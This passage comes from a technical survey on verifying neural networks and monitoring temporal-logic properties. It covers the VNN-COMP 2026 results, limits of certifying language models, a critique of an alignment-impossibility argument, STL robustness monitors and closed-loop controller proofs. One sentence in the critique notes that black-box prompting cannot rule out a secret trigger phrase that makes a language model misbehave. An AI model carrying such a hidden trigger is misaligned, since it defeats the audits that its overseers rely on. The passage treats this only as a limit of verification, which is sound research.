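Transformers, the networks behind current language models, follow a similar pattern. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, relies on several constructions in which a transformer imitates an arbitrary program, which makes the transformer's non-trivial properties undecidable. These constructions allow unlimited intermediate tokens and need either unlimited precision or precision that grows with the length of the text. Agarwal accepts that the result does not cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. Such a model has finitely many possible prompts, but far too many to check individually. GPT-2, a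 small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts.

Transformers also contain operations that the exact methods for ReLU networks cannot handle. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, involve exponentials and divisions and so fall outside linear arithmetic. Verifiers approximate these operations with linear upper and lower bounds. Splitting helps less than with ReLU, because each part of a split curve is still curved and needs its own approximation.

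### What the tools solved in 2026

VNN-COMP provides the broadest evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark's designers set a time limit for every instance, and the limits for a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. On each benchmark the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and otherwise goes into an extended track.

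Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks for 2025, when the final ranking included seven tools. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, with 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in the extended one. The regular track contained 3,373 instances, and the tools did as follows on them:

| Tool | Settled | "Holds" | "Violated" | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
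| vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
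| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

SobolBox's 204 "holds" answers come from sampling and are not proofs. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances, but this share is weak evidence about networks in general, because the benchmark designers choose the instances, and several of them removed the properties that simple bound propagation could prove.

Verification of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks has become much faster. Early runs on the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the 116-second limit per instance, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

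### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The two vision transformers in another benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 instances. The other 77 account for more than a third of the 209 instances it failed to settle in the whole regular track. These transformers are also simpler than ordinary vision transformers. They have only two or three layers, and they replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends.

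One reason is the size of the input region. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, while the transformer properties let all 3,072 colour values change at once. If a unit is connected to all 3,072 values through weights of size 0.05, and every value can shift by 1/255, the unit's sum can shift by 3,072 × 0.05/255, or about 0.6. If only the three values of one pixel can shift, the sum moves by at most 0.0006. A sum that moves so little rarely crosses zero, so few ReLU units are unstable and most of VGG-16 behaves like a linear function, however many parameters it has.

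Widening each input's range can also make more units unstable. In the previous section's example network, the two sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Around the point (0.6, 0.2), a range of ±0.1 keeps both sums positive, and the output is exactly 2x₁. With ±0.3, the second sum can be negative, so its unit becomes unstable. With ±0.5, both units are unstable.

Transformers are also harder to verify because attention multiplies varying quantities together and applies softmax to the results. Both steps need looser approximations than ReLU does.

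Other benchmarks confirm that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the two best tools settled 20 of its 21 instances. In another, tools must determine whether a controller keeps a small drone stable over a wide region of states. Its network has 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 instances, but no other tool settled more than nine.

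How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 properties. For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for ε = 2/255, the timeout rates were 6.6% and 14.3%. For the two trained for the much wider ε = 8/255, the rate was 1.3%. Training for a wider range probably leaves fewer unstable units, but it also lowers accuracy. The classifiers trained for 8/255 classified about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained for 2/255.

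Even the function a network computes does not determine the cost. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. One way to do this uses the identity

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z),

which holds for any t. If a unit's sum z is always positive, choosing a t inside its range replaces that stable unit with two unstable ones and changes no output. On a benchmark of 120 original and rewritten instances, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled everything, while n2v settled 33.

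### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, often 32-bit, and rounds at each step. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add long sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

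Suppose the true maximum of an output is 2.4999999 and the property requires y ≤ 2.5. A proof over the real numbers is correct, but rounding could push the output just above 2.5 on some machine. Conversely, a genuine counterexample that slightly exceeds the limit may disappear when another machine runs the network. The verifier's own arithmetic can also cause errors, since a bound rounded the wrong way may exclude values the network can reach. PyRAT's developers state that it remains sound despite rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they do not claim this for GPUs.

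Competition organisers have to decide what counts as a counterexample under these conditions. In 2025, some tools submitted counterexamples with outputs that differed from those the reference software, ONNX Runtime, computed for the same inputs. Kaulen and colleagues discarded the submitted outputs and kept only the inputs. Earlier competitions also accepted inputs whose outputs came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the question. If an output can reach 2.49995 but never 2.5, one tool can correctly prove y < 2.5 while another submits a counterexample that is accepted under a tolerance of 0.0001.

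The 2026 rules therefore require the input to meet the property's conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools. These rules make the verdicts reproducible, but the verdicts still depend on the machine because the reference run also rounds.

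Rounding explains only some of the wrong answers. Agate's developer attributes its bad result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalised answers, 86 came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, and those penalties cancelled the points for 963 correct answers there. Without them, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth. The winner's only penalty came from the benchmark with well-hidden counterexamples. The published count includes missing counterexamples, so it does not show how many of these answers were false proofs.

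A verifier can also have no recorded errors on a benchmark because the benchmark could not reveal them. ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

### How far verification reaches into language models

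The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 appears to be the largest language model with a reported check of its output over a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model's predicted next token stays the same when the vectors representing the input text shift slightly. For shifts within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples.

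This is local robustness for one text and one token. Most of the shifted vectors don't correspond to any text, and a radius of 0.002 is almost certainly too small to turn one ordinary word into another. The result therefore doesn't cover a paraphrase of the text or the rest of the model's answer.

The method also gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. It enlarges its bounds by a safety factor of 2, but this factor has been checked only with random sampling and attacks, so an untested input could still fall outside the bounds. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but only the factor of 2 eliminated false verdicts in the tests.

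*BEAVER* (2025) fixes the prompt and considers all possible responses to it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. BEAVER explores this tree, and a separate program checks whether each complete response satisfies the property. If the responses checked so far include acceptable ones with a total probability of 0.55 and unacceptable ones with 0.05, the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.55 and 0.95. Checking more responses narrows the interval, and the bounds are sound whenever the search stops. The bounds hold only for that prompt, and a program must be able to check the property.

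Work on larger models has so far relied on assumptions in place of proofs. *BlockCert* (2025) studies TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. It compares the model with a reconstruction built from separately certified blocks. The proof assistant Lean checks the theorem that combines the blocks' errors into a total, but the errors come from measurements on a set of prompts, and the theorem assumes a limit on how much each block can amplify a change. *BlockCert* states that it offers no formal guarantee for all inputs.

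### Agarwal's impossibility argument

Agarwal uses the hardness results above to argue that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable when certifying that an AI system is aligned over an unbounded range of inputs. "Aligned" means roughly that the system behaves as intended, and "tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The procedure must answer "aligned" or "unaligned", so a verifier that answers "unknown" for an aligned system counts as incomplete.

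The first of the paper's two theorems restates the known results that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can imitate any program. This is right about the worst case, if P ≠ NP, but it matters less to a developer who wants to certify one particular network. The developer can choose an architecture and a training method that make verification easier, and can retrain if the verifier returns "unknown". Agarwal also cites the rapidly growing number of linear regions in deep networks, but a verifier need not check each region separately, since one bound can cover many.

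The second theorem is meant to hold even for a verifier with unlimited computing power, if it makes finitely many queries. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 that outputs 1 when x > θ and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the interval. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A verifier that tests only points outside that gap must give both the same verdict, so if it is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one.

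This argument doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because such a verifier can look up θ and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole network, but the proof assumes that the verifier gets only the outputs at the points it queries. The tools in the previous section compute bounds from the weights instead.

The example is weak even for a verifier that can only run the classifier, because one that has the specification would test x = 0.05, and that single query gives the right verdict for every θ except exactly 0.05. Agarwal avoids this problem in the lower bound on the number of missed systems by placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries.

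For richer systems, the theorem does limit testing from outside. An auditor who can only send prompts to a language model cannot rule out a secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour. But if P = NP, verifiers that read the weights would have a sound, complete and tractable procedure for linear properties of ReLU networks. Agarwal's claim that this second barrier would remain if P = NP is therefore false in at least this important case.

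An unbounded range of inputs does not by itself prevent verification either, because undecidability comes from computations of unlimited length. For example, Bollig's small network from the first section computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, the output is never less than x₁ for any pair of real inputs.

Both theorems also assume that the specification is given as a function that assigns every possible system an alignment score between 0 and 1. They are about whether a procedure can tell which systems score high enough. In the example, the function is the share of inputs on which the classifier outputs 1. For a language model, someone would first have to define the function, and the theorems do not address whether anyone could.

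## Signal temporal logic and the monitors that evaluate it

The properties in the previous sections constrain a network's output for a single input. Many requirements instead concern a whole run. For example, a turn must follow every warning within ten seconds. Temporal logics express these requirements, and monitors check them on recorded traces.

### From linear temporal logic to real-valued signals

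Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run as a sequence of discrete steps. At each step, an atomic proposition such as "the warning is on" is either true or false. LTL combines these propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds four temporal operators:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always", from "globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
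- F p ("eventually", from "finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

In linear temporal logic, the formula G(warning → F turn) requires a turn at some point after every warning, but a turn an hour later would satisfy it. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, so F[0,10] turn requires the turn within ten seconds. Both logics take the truth of each proposition as given.

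Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which starts from measured values instead. Its basic facts are predicates of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the current values of the signals. If g is the gap to the car ahead in metres, "the gap is at least 5 metres" becomes g − 5 ≥ 0. A trace satisfies a formula at time t under these conditions:

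- f(x) ≥ 0: the value of f at time t is at least 0.
- ¬φ: the trace does not satisfy φ at time t.
- φ ∧ ψ: it satisfies both φ and ψ at time t.
- G[a,b] φ: it satisfies φ at every time from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ: it satisfies φ at some time from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ: it satisfies ψ at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ at every time from t to t′.

The trace as a whole satisfies a formula if it does so at time 0. Because the operators nest, a short formula can express a fairly complicated requirement. Maler and Ničković (2012), in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example in which a signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, x must also come between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

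G(|x| < 6 ∧ (trigger switches on → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1))

Tools differ in how they define "until". One example is the rule "the warning stays on until the driver brakes, between 2 and 5 seconds from now". *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) uses the definition above, which requires the warning to be on from the start. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) requires it only from second 2. If the warning comes on after one second and stays on until the driver brakes after three, the trace violates the formula under the first definition but satisfies it under the second.

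### The robustness value

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a gap of 5.01 metres from one of 50. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore assign each trace a number, the robustness value ρ. Its definition follows the structure of the formula:

ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))

ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)

ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))

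ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))

ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b

ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b

ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′)

Donzé and colleagues use this form, in which the value of a predicate f ≥ 0 is f. Fainekos and Pappas instead use the distance between the signal and the boundary of the region where the predicate holds. The two values are equal for g − 5 ≥ 0.

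A trace satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the trace may do either. For example, a gap of exactly 5 metres gives ρ = 0 for both "at least 5" and "more than 5", but satisfies only "at least 5".

Fainekos and Pappas describe the size of ρ as the radius of a tube around the signal, and prove that every signal inside the tube gets the same verdict. The real margin, the radius of the widest such tube, may be larger. Suppose a signal stays at 0 and the rule requires it always to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule, because the two ranges together cover everything between −2 and 2. But each range on its own leaves a margin of only 1, so ρ is 1. For a satisfied formula that contains only predicates, "and" and "always", ρ equals the real margin.

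The margin is in the units of the predicates, so a rule about both a gap in metres and a speed in metres per second takes the minimum of two quantities that are not comparable. Whoever writes the rule has to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects which quantity determines the result.

### A worked example

A sensor measures gaps of 9, 6, 4, 3, 6 and 8 metres at seconds 0 to 5. The rule is that at every second from 0 to 3, if the gap is below 5 metres, it is at least 5 again within 2 seconds:

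φ = G[0,3] (g < 5 → F[0,2] g ≥ 5)

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness value is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). For this rule, −ρ(A) is the current margin, g − 5, and ρ(B) is the largest margin from now until 2 seconds later. That window includes the current second, so the implication's robustness value is the largest margin in the window.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
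| Gap g | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Margin g − 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest margin from now to 2 seconds later | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | | |

At second 2, for example, the margins in the window are −1, −2 and 1, so the value is 1. "Always" takes the minimum of the four values 4, 1, 1 and 3, so ρ = +1 and the trace satisfies the rule.

This verdict holds as long as every sensor reading is off by less than 1 metre. If errors can reach 1.5 metres, the real gap at second 1 might be 4.5 metres instead of 6. The gap would then be below 5 metres at seconds 1, 2 and 3, which breaks the rule. The guarantee covers errors in the values but not in their timing. If the gap were still 3 metres at second 4 and reached 6 only at second 5, the rule would fail at second 2.

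The value ρ measures how close the trace comes to breaking this rule, not how dangerous the situation is. If the gap at second 3 were 0, meaning a collision, ρ would still be +1, because one second later the gap is back to 6 metres.

### Offline monitoring

An offline monitor runs after the trace is complete. It starts with the predicates, as in the table, and computes each subformula's value at every time before moving on to the larger one that contains it.

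The obvious way to evaluate "eventually" is to search the whole window again at each reading, which takes longer for longer windows. Donzé and colleagues instead adapt an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that keeps a list of candidates for the maximum. A candidate leaves the list when it drops out of the window, or when a value at least as large arrives, since it can then never be the maximum again. On the margins in the example, the list changes as follows:

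- After second 2, it contains 4, 1 and −1. The largest, 4, is the value for second 0.
- At second 3, the 4 drops out of the window and −2 joins the list. The largest is now 1, which is the value for second 1.
- At second 4, the old 1 drops out, and a new 1 arrives and removes −1 and −2. The value for second 2 is 1.
- At second 5, a 3 arrives and removes the 1. The value for second 3 is 3.

Each reading enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the running time is proportional to the length of the trace and does not depend on the window. Donzé and colleagues measured this with Breach, a tool that uses the algorithm. On 100,000 readings, "eventually" took about 0.02 seconds whether the window was 1 or 30 time units long. The version of S-TaLiRo they compared it with took 17 seconds for the shorter window and 27 for the longer.

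Nested formulas can take longer to evaluate. If the monitor considers only the moments when readings are taken, and these are evenly spaced, each operator needs one pass, so the time is proportional to the formula's size times the trace's length. Donzé and colleagues instead connect the readings with straight lines. The minimum of two such signals has a new corner wherever they cross, and nested operators can multiply these corners, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. For random formulas about 20 operators deep, the result sometimes had more than 10,000 times as many points as the original signal. Donzé and colleagues doubt that this happens often in practice, because deeply nested formulas are hard to understand and people rarely write them.

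### Between the readings

A monitor's verdict can depend on how it fills in the signal between readings. The worked example considered only whole seconds. If the monitor connects the readings with straight lines, the gap falls below 5 metres at second 1.5 and returns to 5 only at about second 3.67, more than 2 seconds later. The rule fails at second 1.6, when the gap is 4.8 metres, because the gap stays at or below 4.8 metres through second 3.6. The robustness value is −0.2 instead of +1.

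In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) instead assume that each reading stays valid until the next one. The gap is then below 5 from second 2 until second 4, and the value is +1 again. The readings alone don't determine which assumption is closer to what the car did.

Maler and Ničković describe a related problem in which a signal may cross a threshold and return between two readings, so a small shift in the sampling times can change the verdict. Some circuit simulators avoid this by taking smaller steps near the threshold. A sensor on a moving car cannot recover missed readings, but whoever writes the rule can add a safety margin to the threshold, as Maler and Ničković also suggest.

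A limit on how fast the signal can change lets us calculate how large that margin should be. Fainekos and Pappas write E for the most the signal can change between consecutive readings. If the readings are evenly spaced and fall on the formula's time bounds, the robustness values of the continuous signal and the readings differ by at most E. A robustness value above E for the readings therefore proves that the continuous signal satisfies the rule, and a value below −E proves that the signal violates it.

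If the gap can change by at most 3 metres per second, one reading per second makes E equal to 3, so a value of +1 doesn't show whether the rule holds between readings. If the gap follows the straight lines, 20 readings per second would give a value of −0.2 and reduce E to 0.15, which is enough to prove that the rule fails. With ten readings per second, E would be 0.3, which is too large to determine whether the rule holds.

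Missing readings can also make a monitor's result wrong. Fainekos and Pappas point out that a monitor that considers only the sampled moments treats "always" as true when its window contains no readings. If the car's distance sensor stops reporting for the whole window, the monitor counts the rule "the gap must always be at least 5 metres" as satisfied, whatever the actual gap is. A monitor should check separately that readings are arriving.

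### Online monitoring with upper and lower bounds

An online monitor runs alongside the system, so it must evaluate an unfinished trace. Deshmukh and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the final robustness value. A reading that has arrived contributes its exact margin, while a future reading contributes the whole range of possible margins. The monitor then takes minima and maxima of the lower and upper bounds separately, using one candidate list for each.

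If the gap in the example always lies between 0 and 100 metres, an unknown margin lies between −5 and 95. The bounds then develop as follows:

| Latest reading | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 0 | −5 | 95 | unknown |
| Second 1 | −5 | 95 | unknown |
| Second 2 | −5 | 4 | unknown |
| Second 3 | −2 | 1 | unknown |
| Second 4 | 1 | 1 | satisfied |
| Second 5 | 1 | 1 | satisfied |

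A positive lower bound means the trace will satisfy the rule whatever happens next, and a negative upper bound means the trace will violate it. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". If the signal's range is unknown, the monitor can use minus and plus infinity for missing values, as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) does.

The rule applies up to second 3 and looks 2 seconds ahead, so its horizon is second 5. In general, the verdict is guaranteed to be final only once the data reach second 5. On this trace it is final at second 4, because the gap of 6 metres at that point meets the requirement for both second 2 and second 3. With gaps of 9, 6, 6, 3 and 4 metres, the verdict would still be unknown at second 4, because whether the gap recovers in time would depend on the reading at second 5.

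These bounds never produce a wrong verdict, but they can delay one. They are not always the tightest possible for formulas that use the same future reading in opposite directions, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that they always are. For example, "at second 5, the gap is at least 5 or below 5" cannot fail, and its robustness value is never negative, but the computed lower bound is −5 until the reading arrives because the method treats the two halves as independent. Interval bound propagation loses precision for the same reason.

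Longer time bounds require more memory, though they don't increase the processing time per reading. The monitor may have to store every reading that can still affect the result, and with one reading every 5 milliseconds, a 60-second window contains 12,000 of them. An "always" with no end time can require less memory. If it applies directly to a predicate, the monitor needs to store only the smallest margin so far. If it applies to a formula with its own time bounds, the monitor must also store the values inside that formula's horizon.

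A monitor that reaches a verdict early can save simulation time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their monitor on a diesel engine model that needs 5 seconds to simulate 1 second of operation. For one rule against overshooting a limit, the monitor ended 801 of 1,000 simulations early and cut total simulation time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. For another version of the rule, which required the whole trace, it saved no time and added less than 0.2% to the total.

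The monitor also updates stored values instead of recomputing everything at each reading. This made it about 13 to 84 times as fast in nine tests of robot programs written by students. Its running time was below 1% of the simulation time in seven of the tests and about 10% in the worst.

### Verdicts that never arrive

If every temporal operator in a formula has a time limit, a complete trace up to the horizon always settles the verdict, apart from the borderline case of a robustness value of zero. Without time limits, some verdicts may never arrive. A monitor can report "true" only if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, and "false" only if every continuation violates it. This has different consequences for different formulas:

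- "The gap is always at least 5 metres": one bad reading refutes it, but no finite trace can confirm it.
- "The gap is eventually at least 5 metres": one good reading confirms it, but no finite trace can refute it.
- "A turn eventually follows every warning": no finite trace can confirm or refute it. After any warning a turn may still come, and after any turn there may be a new warning that no turn ever follows.

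A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict. The rule about warnings is not monitorable, even with a faster algorithm or a better sensor. Adding a ten-second deadline makes it monitorable, because a monitor can report a violation once ten seconds have passed after a warning without a turn.

Some monitors return a number even for non-monitorable formulas. One such formula is G F (g ≥ 5), which requires the gap to keep returning to at least 5 metres forever. Deshmukh and colleagues show that a monitor for this formula needs no stored readings, because the formula's robustness value always equals the latest margin if the trace is treated as ending now. In the example, that value is −2 at second 3 and +1 at second 4. It describes only the current state, and the next reading may reverse it.

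Deadlines allow a monitor to reach a verdict, but not necessarily immediately. Mamouras, Chattopadhyay and Wang construct monitors whose output may lag behind the signal by a bounded delay. For the part of the gap rule inside "always", a delay of 2 seconds is enough. This delay is acceptable for logs that engineers read later, but a car may need to brake sooner.

### Predictive monitors

A predictive monitor forecasts the missing readings, for example with a neural network trained on earlier runs, and calculates the robustness value of the completed trace. If, at second 2, it forecasts gaps of 3.5, 6.5 and 8 metres for the next three seconds, it predicts a robustness value of +1, two seconds before the bounds become conclusive. But the forecast may be wrong, and Deshmukh and colleagues warn that nobody can formally trust such a value while data are missing.

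Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses the errors of past forecasts to give a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. A simple version for 95% works as follows:

1. Collect 99 complete traces that played no part in training the forecaster.
2. For each trace, forecast everything after second 2 and calculate the predicted robustness value. Subtract the actual value to find how far the forecast was too optimistic.
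3. Sort the 99 differences and call the 95th smallest C.
4. On a new trace, make a forecast at second 2 and subtract C from the predicted robustness value.

With a probability of at least 95%, the actual value is no lower than the predicted value minus C. If the predicted value is +1 and C is 0.8, the result is +0.2, and the monitor predicts that the trace will satisfy the rule. If C is 1.5, the result is −0.5, and the monitor makes no such prediction. In general, with n traces and an accepted failure probability δ, C is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest difference, where the brackets mean rounding up.

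This holds because, if the new trace is of the same kind as the 99 others, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all are sorted. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, or a higher chance if there are ties. The argument works for any forecaster, but a poor one gives a larger C, so the monitor can predict satisfaction less often.

The guarantee requires the 100 traces to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This holds if they are independent samples from the same distribution. It may fail if the car moves from dry roads to snow, if its developers update the controller, or if the car brakes whenever the monitor warns but did not do so when the 99 traces were collected. Ordinary conformal prediction cannot detect such changes by itself.

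Even when the assumption holds, the 95% guarantee is an average over all runs, so in about 50 of 1,000 runs the actual value may fall below its predicted limit. If only 50 runs break the rule, the monitor could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one forecast per run. A monitor that makes five forecasts during a run needs a stricter level for each, such as 99%, to keep the chance that all five limits hold at 95% or higher.

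### Current tools and robustness as a score

Breach and S-TaLiRo are long-established tools for calculating robustness values. Chevallier and colleagues note that both handle unevenly spaced readings, but that their code is handwritten and so may contain errors. They also note that the robustness values are not differentiable, which makes them hard to use for training neural networks.

Training usually adjusts a network by following the gradient of a score. The ordinary robustness value is awkward to use as that score because it depends on very few readings. In the worked example, it depends only on the 6-metre gaps at seconds 1 and 4, so small changes to the other four gaps don't affect it. STLCG++ (2025), one of the newer tools that aim to make STL usable in training, provides gradients but requires evenly spaced readings.

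GradSTL accepts readings at any spacing and covers the whole logic, including "until" and nested operators. Chevallier and colleagues defined its calculations in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that a positive or negative value always matches the yes-or-no verdict. They generated the program automatically from these definitions, which removes one source of the bugs that affect hand-written verifiers. The proof concerns the readings the program receives, so it does not show that they represent the underlying signal well. Chevallier and colleagues note that the choice of sampling times can change whether a rule is true or false.

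Robustness values can also serve directly as a training goal. In *STL2vec*, Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Takai (2021) trained a recurrent network as a controller to maximize the average robustness value over several rules. The network takes an encoding of the chosen rule as an extra input, so a user can change the rule without training a new controller.

Other tools use robustness values to search for violations. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) checks control programs that run in a repeated cycle. A program with three possible paths per cycle has about 3.5 billion path sequences over 20 cycles, too many to simulate. RampoNN groups these sequences and bounds each group's robustness value. It discards the groups whose lower bound is positive and searches the rest for an actual violation.

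In tests on a water tank controller and an automotive engine controller, RampoNN sped up the search for violations by up to 98.27%. It represents the physical system with a neural network and assumes a known limit on that network's error. If the real error is larger, a group that RampoNN discarded may contain a violation.

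## Proving temporal properties of a system steered by a network

A monitor checks one run at a time. To prove that every run of a car or an aircraft satisfies a temporal property, a verifier needs a model of the machine as well as the network, because each affects what the other does next. The network receives the state (positions, speeds, angles) and outputs a control, such as an acceleration. The physical system, which engineers call the plant, moves under that control, and the network receives the new state. This cycle is called the closed loop. In most models, the network acts at fixed intervals, called control periods, and the control stays constant during each one.

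A differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), usually describes the plant. It gives the rate at which the state x changes under the control u. The verifier starts from a set of possible initial states and repeats four steps:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set, with the methods that verifiers use for a single pass.
2. Enclose every solution of the differential equation over one control period, for every state in the set and every control within the bounds.
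3. Check the property against this enclosure, which also covers the moments between control updates.
4. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the next set.

### How the error grows

Suppose the state is a single number x, and one cycle changes it to 2x + u. Without control, x doubles every time. The network computes

u = 1.5·ReLU(−x) − 1.5·ReLU(x),

which always equals −1.5x, so each cycle really halves x. The initial states lie between −1 and 1, and the property is that x always stays between −2 and 2. It is true with plenty of room.

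Plain intervals fail in the first cycle. They give u a range of −1.5 to 1.5 and 2x a range of −2 to 2, so the next state could lie between −3.5 and 3.5. This ignores that the control always opposes the state.

Linear bounds keep part of that relation. Both ReLU units are unstable, and enclosing each between parallel lines gives u = −1.5x with an error of up to 0.75 either way. The next state is x/2 ± 0.75, which lies between −1.25 and 1.25. The set has grown by a quarter when it should have halved. The next cycle starts from this larger set, so the ReLU error grows in proportion, and the bound rises to 1.56, 1.95 and then 2.44. In the fourth cycle the verifier can no longer prove the property.

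Splitting the initial set at zero solves the problem because, on each half, both units are stable and the bounds are exact. Tools for closed loops therefore split initial sets a great deal.

### The adaptive cruise control benchmark

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's 12 benchmarks. In one, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes.

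The controller has five layers of 20 units. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. Its output is an acceleration command, which it updates every 0.1 seconds. Each car has a position, a speed and an acceleration, and the acceleration follows the command with a short lag. The lead car receives a constant command of −2 metres per second squared. The required distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the following car's speed v, so in STL the property is

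G[0,5] (D − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0),

where D is the distance between the cars. The lead car starts at 90 to 110 metres and the follower at 10 to 11, so the initial gap is at least 79 metres. The follower starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, which requires about 52.

All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property. Immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The proof required 50 cycles, but the large margin allows a lot of over-approximation.

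The same margin limits what the proof shows. Under the benchmark's equations, a follower that never braked and held 30.2 metres per second would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, and would break the rule less than two seconds later. The proof therefore excludes a controller that speeds up too much, but it does not show that this one brakes in time.

### What the tools settled in 2026

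The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, some with several controllers or starting conditions. An instance counts as settled in the table only if the tool covered the full initial set.

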